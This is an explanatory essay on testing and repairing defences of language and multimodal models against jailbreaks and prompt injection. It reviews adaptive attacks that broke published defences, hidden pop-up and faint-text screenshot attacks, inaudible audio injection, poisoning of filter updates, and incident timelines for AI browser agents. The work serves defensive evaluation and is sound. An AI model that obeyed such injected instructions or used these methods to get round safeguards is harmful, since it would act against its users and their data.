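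A test can't put an upper bound on what future attacks can achieve, but a system's design sometimes can, for example when ordinary software fixes an email's recipient in advance. Testing such a design is still useful because the software may have bugs.

### Attackers with limited budgets

Attackers have limited money and patience, so a defence may be good enough if breaking it costs more than it's worth. *TRACE* (2026) measures the cost of a successful attack by dividing an attacker's average spending per request by the success rate. For example, an attacker who makes 20 attempts per request on an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests needs 25 attempts per success. If the same attacker makes 60 attempts per request against the defended model and succeeds on 10%, that rises to 600 attempts per success, or 24 times as many.

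An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), image attacks aimed at a harmfulness detector succeeded 25.6% of the time when the attacker couldn't alter the image to fool it, and 46.8% of the time when the largest alterations were allowed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that more queries bring the measured result steadily closer to the worst case for a given pool of attacks. But that pool contains only known attacks, and a new one could suddenly make success much easier.

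Limiting attempts on the product also doesn't stop attackers from practicing elsewhere. Wang and colleagues built attacks on one public purifier, a program that cleans up images before they reach a classifier. The same images then beat other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries to them, though all the purifiers fed the same classifier, which must have helped. An attacker could prepare this way on a public system and make only one attempt on the real one.

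### What 300 failed attempts are worth

Failed attempts are still evidence. If each attempt on the screenshot assistant succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as the 300 tested.

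That condition is easy to break. If the testers had 30 ideas and wrote each in ten different ways, all ten versions of an idea might succeed or fail together. The test would then effectively contain 30 attempts, and the bound would rise to 9.5%. The condition also fails if 5% of attacks after launch use a method that was missing from the test and always works. The overall success rate could then be about 6%, even though the original calculation was correct. An attacker who knows the method will use it for every attack, so that attacker's success rate will be 100%.

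Random testing is especially bad at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is safe when the attacker is skilled. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness. The weak text attack in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 study found only 11.1% of the solutions known to exist, so by Bayes' rule, a failed search with that detection rate would lower the developer's estimate only to 47%. A failed search by a team that finds 90% of existing weaknesses would lower it to 9%. But the 90% figure can be estimated only from familiar kinds of weakness, and it may not hold for a kind that nobody has thought of.

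### Twelve defences that passed their first tests

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that did well in their designers' tests. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied mainly on hiding the gradients that attackers follow. They worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines advising designers to assume that the attacker knows the defence, ask what could defeat it, and try that. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13 defences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

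Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All their attacks follow one loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the best candidates and use them to propose better ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

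- **Gradients:** they used GCG, the 2023 text attack.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model gets five tries per session to improve an input, and training adjusts its weights according to the scores.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising inputs so far, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

They attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work against it. The table gives the best automated result. The tests of agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

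| How the defence works | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting 99, RPO 98, Prompt Sandwiching 95 |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100, StruQ 100, MetaSecAlign 96 |
| Filters text with a separate model | PromptGuard 94, Protect AI 90, Model Armor 90, PIGuard 71 |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel 100, MELON 89 |

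MetaSecAlign had reported that 2% of attacks from a fixed set succeeded. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of 15 defences, the detector Data Sentinel caught every prompt injection. It checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text, and the attack learned to redirect the model while leaving it able to repeat the key.

The MELON defence runs an agent a second time with a different request and looks for repeated actions. On a Llama model, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already warned that a defence should keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it.

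The results for GPT-5 Mini are probably the most instructive. Nasr and colleagues tested it alone and with each of seven defences, and fixed attacks never worked in any of these eight set-ups. Adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the set-up. The fixed test therefore gave the same score to systems that differed a lot in how well they resisted adaptive search.

In the contest, people defeated all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of them took part and the search ran once per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

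Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers unusually large budgets because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all. But where the search succeeded, the typical first success took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An ordinary attacker who can see how the agent responds could easily make that many.

They also noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that the search found. The defences had failed against careful adaptations of familiar ideas. A near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will handle other attacks of known kinds, and even weaker evidence of how it will handle future ones.

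The study left out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results therefore don't show that every defence fails. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

### Retests of multimodal defences

Nasr and colleagues tested only text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent test for images in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They showed web agents ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up had a button that led to a page or file the attacker controlled, and the screenshot didn't show the destination.

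The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. A language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, based on how the defence or the agent responded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the harmful step, such as typing into the false sign-in page, before any alarm. On average, attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 92.0% of the time across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

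Those figures are very close to the text results. But they reflect the combined effect of a hidden destination and an adapted pop-up, so the averages alone don't show how much the adaptation added. The attackers also couldn't make faint pixel changes, which might have helped them further.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of adaptation better. It studied altered images that make a model's confidence a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Averaging over noisy copies of the image seemed to help against images made for the undefended system, but it failed in every case tested against images made with the averaging in mind. Those tests didn't cover all four models in the study.

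Testers can also attribute a result to the wrong component. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests through guardrail models (guards) that screen a main model's inputs. One text-only guard blocked all 100 requests when they were typed and none when the same words were in an image. The guard never received the image, so the second result doesn't measure its accuracy.

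The total number of refusals can hide such a failure. With one main model, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 image requests, and a system with a multimodal guard refused all 100. The multimodal guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, while the text-only guard produced none. When the researchers switched to a main model that usually complies, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with the text-only guards and 2% with the multimodal one. A developer who replaces the main model could therefore lose protection that came from that model, not from the guard.

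Zhang, Guan and colleagues also found that some test programs overstate how well guards work. When an attack disguises a request, these programs show the guard the original request instead of the disguised version. One guard blocked 98 of 100 requests when tested this way, but only 28 to 30 when it saw the disguised versions an attacker would send.

Much multimodal testing still relies on fixed attacks. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) compared 13 defences using four attack methods, which can expose weak defences but can't establish that one is strong. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reviewed four defences for text or multimodal models that use diffusion to clean inputs by adding and removing noise. Nobody had yet attacked any of them by computing gradients through the cleaning step. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists adaptive white-box attacks among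 the things it didn't test, a gap that should concern a developer about to add voice messages.

### Why measuring progress has become harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks has become harder since it moved from image classifiers to language models. Their position paper for the machine learning conference ICML is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

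The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. An image classifier that calls a cat a toaster is plainly wrong, but people disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful. Researchers studying classifiers could also limit how much an attacker changed a picture, whereas a language model's user can type anything. If every input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then so does asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence, which reveals nothing new.

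Finding the worst attack is also harder because gradients work poorly on text. The strongest attacks therefore often come from people, and a defender can't generate those automatically to train against. Scoring also adds errors. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that scores them, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat last year's test on the same system.

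With multimodal models, a white-box test can again be fairly convincing for small pixel changes, because these have a clear limit and useful gradients. But the model's answers are still free text, and planted sentences or spoken instructions have no natural limit. The developer of the screenshot assistant could end up with good evidence about faint pixel changes but poor evidence about readable instructions, which most attackers can make more easily.

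In response to the objection that newer models are harder to attack, Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but doubt that resistance to the best attacks has improved much. GPT-5 Mini's results are consistent with this view, since it resisted every fixed attack but often failed against adaptive ones. Resistance to typical attacks is still useful to a company whose attackers mostly copy prompts from the internet. The paper's title also overstates its argument, because difficulty in measuring progress doesn't prove that there is none.

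Another objection is that the field has stopped studying toy problems and started on real ones. Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are showing that a real product can cause harm or making a scientific claim about robustness. Showing harm in a real product is useful even if "harm" is vague, but a scientific claim needs a problem narrow enough to measure.

### Substitutes for future attacks

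Nobody can test against an attack that doesn't exist yet, so testers use substitutes. Each supports a different conclusion:

| Substitute | What a good result supports | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families withheld from training | The defence carries over between known families | The withheld family may resemble the others |
| Deliberately planted weaknesses | The testers can find weaknesses of that kind | Real weaknesses may be harder to find |
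| Attacks dated after the defence | The defence coped with something its designer couldn't have seen | A recent attack may use an old idea |
| Paid adaptive attackers | These people failed, with this knowledge and reward | Others may be more skilled or have more to gain |
| Automated attack research | This search failed with this budget | The program may stay close to published attacks |

*AEGIS* (2026) uses the first method for audio, training a defence on two collections of audio jailbreaks and testing it on a third. Zaro's results for network attacks suggest that this is stricter than testing on new examples from the same collections. However, the third collection can contain the same tricks as the first two, and its attacks were not designed to beat this defence. The method also stops working if the developer keeps adjusting the defence until it scores better on the withheld collection,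 because that collection has then become part of the design process.

Planting flaws in a system measures the testers' skill rather than the strength of the defence. Suppose a colleague secretly puts 20 flaws into the screenshot assistant, and the testers find 16 of them plus eight that nobody planted. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found 80% of the real flaws too, so there were ten and two remain. If real flaws are only half as easy to find, the testers found 40% of them, so there were 20 and 12 remain. The developer can't tell which is true from the number of planted flaws found.

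Early evidence suggests that automated attackers can do much better on exercises than on real defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. Those models are old now, and current ones would surely do better, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to choose testers by their scores on exercises.

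Testing a defence against attacks that appeared after it comes closest to showing how it will handle attacks not yet invented. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, trained an attacking model against GPT-4o without any added defence, then tried it unchanged against four older defences. It succeeded 82% of the time with no defence and between 49% and 64% with one. An earlier attack had succeeded 62% of the time with no defence and between 41% and 50% against the same four. The defences therefore helped against an attack they weren't designed for, and lowered its success rate by more than they lowered the earlier attack's. But the new attack still succeeded more often, so testing with only the earlier one would have understated the remaining risk. An attacker who tuned the method to each defence might well do better. This kind of test also comes late,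 because the product has usually changed by the time newer attacks appear.

Paid attackers give the strongest evidence available before launch if they know how the defence works and have time to study it. Even so, most attempts fail. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model protected by MELON. At that rate, a developer who ran 300 independent attempts would have about a 30% chance of seeing them all fail, even though people had already broken the system.

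The share of successful submissions is also a poor way to compare defences. Against another Gemini model, it was 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

An attack designed with a defence in mind can still be weak. *RATION* (2026) tested a system that controls what AI agents may do. A handwritten attack that drew on knowledge of the system succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attacks, possibly because the fixed attacks had already been optimised against a different agent. A tester should run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

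Automated research is the easiest substitute to repeat, since the developer can run the same search on every new version and notice when something gets worse. But programs such as those in *Claudini* mostly recombine published methods, and they exploit careless scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but showed nothing useful about the defence. A pass also goes out of date as the attacking models improve. *AutoDojo* predicts that its attack will get stronger with the language model that runs it, so a system that passes this year could fail next year without anyone having a new idea.

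For the screenshot assistant, the best use of a limited budget is probably to pay skilled attackers and plant some weaknesses for them to find. An automated search can test later versions, and attacks published after launch can show whether the original confidence was justified. These methods still miss any attack that no tester, program or researcher finds in time.

### A claim that the test supports

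A developer can still make a useful claim to customers about a defence if it states the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that without one, no experiment could prove the claim wrong. An attack outside the threat model doesn't refute the claim, which gives developers a reason to define the threat model narrowly. Customers therefore also need to know which attack routes and attacker goals nobody tested.

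Some attackers' goals are easy to overlook. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make multimodal guards flag safe inputs as unsafe. Such attacks could make an assistant useless to its owner, but a test that counts only the harmful inputs a guard misses would not detect them.

The claim should give the number of attempts but not turn it into a percentage risk, since skilled attackers learn from each failure and their attempts aren't independent. It also needs an expiry date. With invented figures, it might read:

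> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, eight paid testers attacked version 3.2 of the assistant in its default settings. Each had 40 hours, the source code, the filters' instructions and the full text of every answer, but not the language model's weights. The company offered $20,000 for the first attack that sent private mail to an address the user had not approved. The testers made 6,400 attempts through on-screen text, incoming email and resized pictures, and none did this. They did get a false summary past the filters on 31 of 100 test screens, and they found eight of ten weaknesses that a colleague had planted. The company did not test voice messages, attacks computed from the model's weights, attempts to make the filters block harmless screens, or attempts to run up the bill. This claim expires on 20 May 2027, or as soon as the company changes the model, its filters, its tools or its permissions.

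## Detecting and repairing new attacks after release

Suppose that three weeks after launch, someone finds a kind of picture that makes the screenshot assistant write false summaries, and none of the paid testers had tried it. The damage now depends on how soon the developer notices, how soon a repair reaches users, and how well the repair works. A developer can plan for all three before release and measure them, just as it measures attack success rates. But according to *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), most jailbreak defences stay the same after release while attacks keep changing.

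### Robustness with a deadline

Dai and colleagues doubt that any single model can withstand every present and future attack, and their 2024 definition of adversarial resilience sets a deadline for recovery. Let $K(t)$ be the attacks that attackers know at time $t$, $M_t$ the model in use at that time, and $L(M,K)$ the model's error rate under the attacks in $K$. When attackers discover a new attack at time $t'$, a resilient defence meets four conditions:

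- **Known attacks:** the error on attacks known before $t'$ is at most $\delta_k$.
- **The new attack:** the error including the new attack, $L(M_{t'},K(t'))$, is at most $\delta_u$, which can be larger than $\delta_k$.
- **Recovery:** within a time $\Delta t$, an updated model brings the error back down, so that $L(M_{t'+\Delta t},K(t'))\le\delta_k$.
- **Ordinary inputs:** the error on unaltered inputs never exceeds $\delta_c$.

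The developer might set these limits at a 5% success rate for known attacks, 40% for new ones, seven days for recovery and a 2% error rate on ordinary inputs. A new attack that works 35% of the time at first, and less than 5% of the time after six days, is within the limits. The defence fails if the repair takes ten days, or if it takes three days but raises the error rate on ordinary inputs to 6%.

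The seven days start when an attacker first has the attack. If the developer takes five days to notice it, two days are left for the repair.

Dai and colleagues also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the form of the new attack, for example from a published paper or its own security team. The defender can then apply the attack to its own training data, for which it knows the right answers. Under adversarial resilience, the defender has only the inputs it receives in use. It doesn't know which of them an attacker has altered or what the originals looked like, and attackers can send inputs chosen to spoil the update.

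In continual adaptive robustness, the recovery period begins when the defender learns about the attack. Until then, however long that is, the error only has to stay below $\delta_u$. A developer who never noticed an attack could therefore meet this definition for years, so a promise to fix every reported flaw within a week offers little protection against flaws that nobody reports.

### Noticing a new attack

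Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot requests from ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's detector labelled that week's requests, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were all correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, this lowered the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with human labels.

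This self-training works as long as new jailbreaks resemble recent ones closely enough for the current detector to label them correctly. It also needs enough human labels to start with. With human labels from only one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by the detector without retraining.

The detector did badly on sudden changes. Piet and colleagues tried it on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in their data. It caught only 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

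For such cases they built active monitoring, which recognises a jailbreak by what it does:

1. A moderation program checks whether the model's answer is harmful. If it isn't, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

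Active monitoring caught 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. Both had a false alarm rate of about 1%, or about 500 false alarms a day for a service with 50,000 harmless daily requests. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

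All of this evidence comes from text and from attackers who didn't know about the detector. About three quarters of the jailbreaks are also partly simulated, because the researchers drew ten a day from 76 jailbreaks published on a website, with probabilities based on users' votes. The measured speed of change therefore depends somewhat on how well votes reflect use. Attackers who knew about the self-training could switch methods abruptly.

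Recognising attacks by their effect should still work in other modalities. Suppose the screenshot assistant tries to forward mail after reading a certain screen. The developer could show the same screen to a sealed-off copy of the assistant with ten different user requests, such as a translation or a word count. If the copy tries to forward mail every time, the instruction almost certainly came from the screen. This test would work for both faint pixel changes and written words, but could miss an attack that is triggered by only one particular request. Unlike the detectors trained without attack data, which flag unusual internal states, it would also show the developer what the attack does.

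### Repairing a defence from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single successful attack. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with an input filter, and gave the defender one example of each strategy. Another language model imitated each example up to 1,000 times with different harmful requests. The researchers then used the imitations and harmless requests to update the defence in five ways.

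Retraining the filter worked best. It lowered the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies, and more than 15 for variants the defender hadn't seen, such as a different cipher. When the filter was retrained with only the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though this may be partly because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection.

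Some attacks still succeed after reductions this large. If an attack worked 60% of the time before the repair, a 240-fold reduction leaves a success rate of 0.25% for the original strategy, and a 15-fold reduction leaves 4% for a variant. At 1,000 attempts a day, that is two or three successes with the original strategy and 40 with a variant. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence updates might design attacks to exploit this.

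Despite its name, the benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours. It also assumes that a later check can recognise successful jailbreaks, which is the problem that active monitoring is meant to solve. Peng and colleagues set out what else has to be true for rapid response to prevent serious misuse:

- The developer finds new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, for example through monitoring and rewards for people who report flaws.
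- The company can test and release an update quickly.
- The updated defence also stops the variations that attackers try next.
- A single failure does little harm.

They add that it helps if people first try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, because this gives the developer a chance to notice it.

Defending against a new attack doesn't always require retraining the model. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that writes a rule after each successful attack and applies it to later inputs. Each rule describes the attack's method rather than its harmful topic. The system stores the rules outside the model, so a company can use them with a model it only rents. Hu reports that refusals of harmless requests didn't increase as the rules accumulated.

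Training a defence on new attacks can also make it worse at what it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. The filter blocked all the new jailbreaks after a median of two updates, half as many as a version of LlamaGuard, an existing filter. Both were then tested on the kind of data they had originally learned from, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. AdaptiveGuard scored 85% and LlamaGuard 80%.

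Attackers can target the updates too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting 1% of the training examples made filters block up to 100% of certain harmless inputs or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a hidden trigger. They report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards for its more dangerous models, so such attacks could affect deployed systems. Before releasing an updated filter, a developer can test it on a fixed set of examples that people have checked. This would reveal many false alarms, but probably not a trigger that only the attacker knows.

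### What developers report about their own repairs

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair prompted by the company's own testing. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, and the attacker found a new class of them. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new model to all Atlas users.

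The automated attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so OpenAI has some chance of finding attacks first. But it had no such lead when Atlas was new. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief said the company had built systems to detect and block attacks quickly, and Fortune (2025) reported that users were already demonstrating successful attacks. OpenAI's account of the December repair omits how many days it took and the attack success rate before and after.

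When Anthropic announced its browser extension for Claude in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% rate catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company now keeps a library of attacks that have succeeded against its current models and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Eventually no attack in the original test worked against its newer models, so Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks by professional red-teamers.

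On the new test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5, before other safeguards were applied. With all the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The best safeguards from November 2025 hardly helped against the newer attacks, leaving the rate for Opus 4.5 at 16.7%. The perfect score on the old test was therefore evidence of a low $\delta_k$, but not of a low $\delta_u$. Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

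Reports by outsiders are more likely to include dates. The table combines two cases from Brave with two from Rankiteo's *Claude Chrome Extension 0-Click Vulnerability Enables Silent Prompt Injection Attacks*.

| Flaw | Reported to the company | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fellou browser obeys instructions on web pages | 20 August 2025 | Brave published the details on 21 October, with no date for a fix |
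| Comet browser obeys faint text in screenshots | 1 October 2025 | Brave published the details on 21 October, with no date for a fix |
| Claude's Chrome extension trusts too many web addresses | 26 December 2025 | Anthropic released a fix on 15 January 2026 |
| Related flaw in a component from Arkose Labs | 3 February 2026 | A fix was in place by 19 February |

The two flaws with known repair times were in ordinary program code, and took 20 days and at most 16 days to fix. Anthropic fixed the extension by making it accept messages from only one address, and anyone can check whether that works. Tests can't show with the same certainty that retraining has taught a model to ignore faint text in screenshots.

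An attack may still work after a company announces a fix. *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, from Particle.news, reports that Brave could still exploit an earlier flaw in the Comet browser weeks after the claimed patch, though Comet's maker, Perplexity, maintains that it fixed the flaw. The Free Press Journal reports that researchers at the security firm LayerX found a similar problem with Claude's extension. A developer should therefore measure recovery time up to the point when someone outside the repair team has tried the attack and failed.

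Even a starting point for repairing audio attacks is hard to find. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack that imperceptibly alters sound to make a voice model do what the attacker wants. The researchers prepared recordings on models with public weights, then played them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The agents misused their tools in 41% to 65% of the tests. An attacker using untested recordings would probably succeed less often, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on the public models.

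The defences tested were mostly weak. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured how strongly the model relied on the recording rather than the user's request caught 93%, but only 69% when attacks were designed to evade it.

The researchers told the companies what they had found. According to Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Microsoft replied publicly that it offers tools developers can use to add further protection, and Mistral didn't answer a request for comment. Neither company appears to have announced a repair. If the screenshot assistant's developer builds voice messages on another company's model, the developer may have to handle monitoring and repairs itself.

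### Counting successful attacks before the repair

A developer can combine attack success rate and recovery time by estimating how many attacks will succeed before the repair. With $r$ attempts a day, a success rate of $p$ and $T$ days until the repair, the expected number is

$$N=r\,p\,T.$$

Suppose the developer has to choose between two designs, and expects 1,000 attempts a day with a new attack:

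| Design | Success rate (%) | Days until repair | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to update | 60 | 4 | 2,400 |
| Hard to break | 30 | 10 | 3,000 |

The easily updated design suffers fewer successful attacks, although it would have been twice as easy to attack in a test before launch. The other design would need a repair within eight days to suffer as few.

A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. If each repair only divides the success rate by 15, as it might for variants of an attack, there are still 40 successful attacks a day on the easily updated design after its repair and 20 on the design that is hard to break. After 30 days, the totals are 3,440 and 3,400, and the design that is hard to break has the lower total from then on. But if news of the attack spreads and attempts grow by 20% a day, the speed of repair matters more. The totals up to the repair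 are then about 3,200 for the easily updated design and 7,800 for the other.

Faster detection can help more than a stronger defence. Suppose seven of the ten days for the hard-to-break design pass before anyone notices the attack. Using monitoring to detect it within one day would lower the total from 3,000 to 1,200, while halving the success rate would lower it only to 1,500.

The developer can estimate $T$ with a drill. A colleague sends a new attack through test accounts without warning the team. The colleague records when the first alarm goes off and when a working fix reaches every user. The team then repeats its tests on old attacks and ordinary requests to check whether the fix has broken anything else.

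### When one success is too many

Adding up successful attacks makes sense if each one does limited harm that the developer can repair. A picture that makes the assistant write a very long response might cost a few cents each time, so 2,400 such attacks are better than 3,000. But nobody can take back a company's private accounts once the assistant has sent them to a competitor.

At 1,000 attempts a day, the first success would come after an average of about two and a half minutes with the easily updated design and five minutes with the other, too soon for a repair in either case. Even if the attack worked only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success within four days would be 33%.

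For such harms, the developer has to prevent the effect before release, for example by letting the assistant send mail only to approved addresses. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and told security professionals to reduce its impact. The developer can also switch off a feature at the first alarm, which is much faster than retraining a model. But if the alarm comes after the mail is sent, switching off the feature protects only later users.

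### Copies that nobody can recall

The calculation also assumes that the developer can replace the vulnerable version everywhere. It can't do this if the weights are public. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use and modify downloaded models outside the developer's control. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 daily attempts target copies that nobody updates. At a 60% success rate, those copies add 120 successful attacks a day after the repair, or 2,400 in 20 days, and the total keeps growing for as long as people use them.

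A repaired version helps more against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. The person running a copy is usually the victim of a prompt injection, so they have a reason to install the repair. In a jailbreak, that person is the attacker and can keep the old version or remove its filters. Protection against jailbreaks therefore has to be in the weights when the developer publishes them. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising for complex dangers such as help with developing weapons, but developers can't be sure of finding all such material in a very large dataset.

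Public weights can also give the developer of a closed product less warning of an attack. If attackers have practised on a downloaded model, the product's monitoring will not have recorded their early failures, and the first suspicious input it receives may be one that succeeds.
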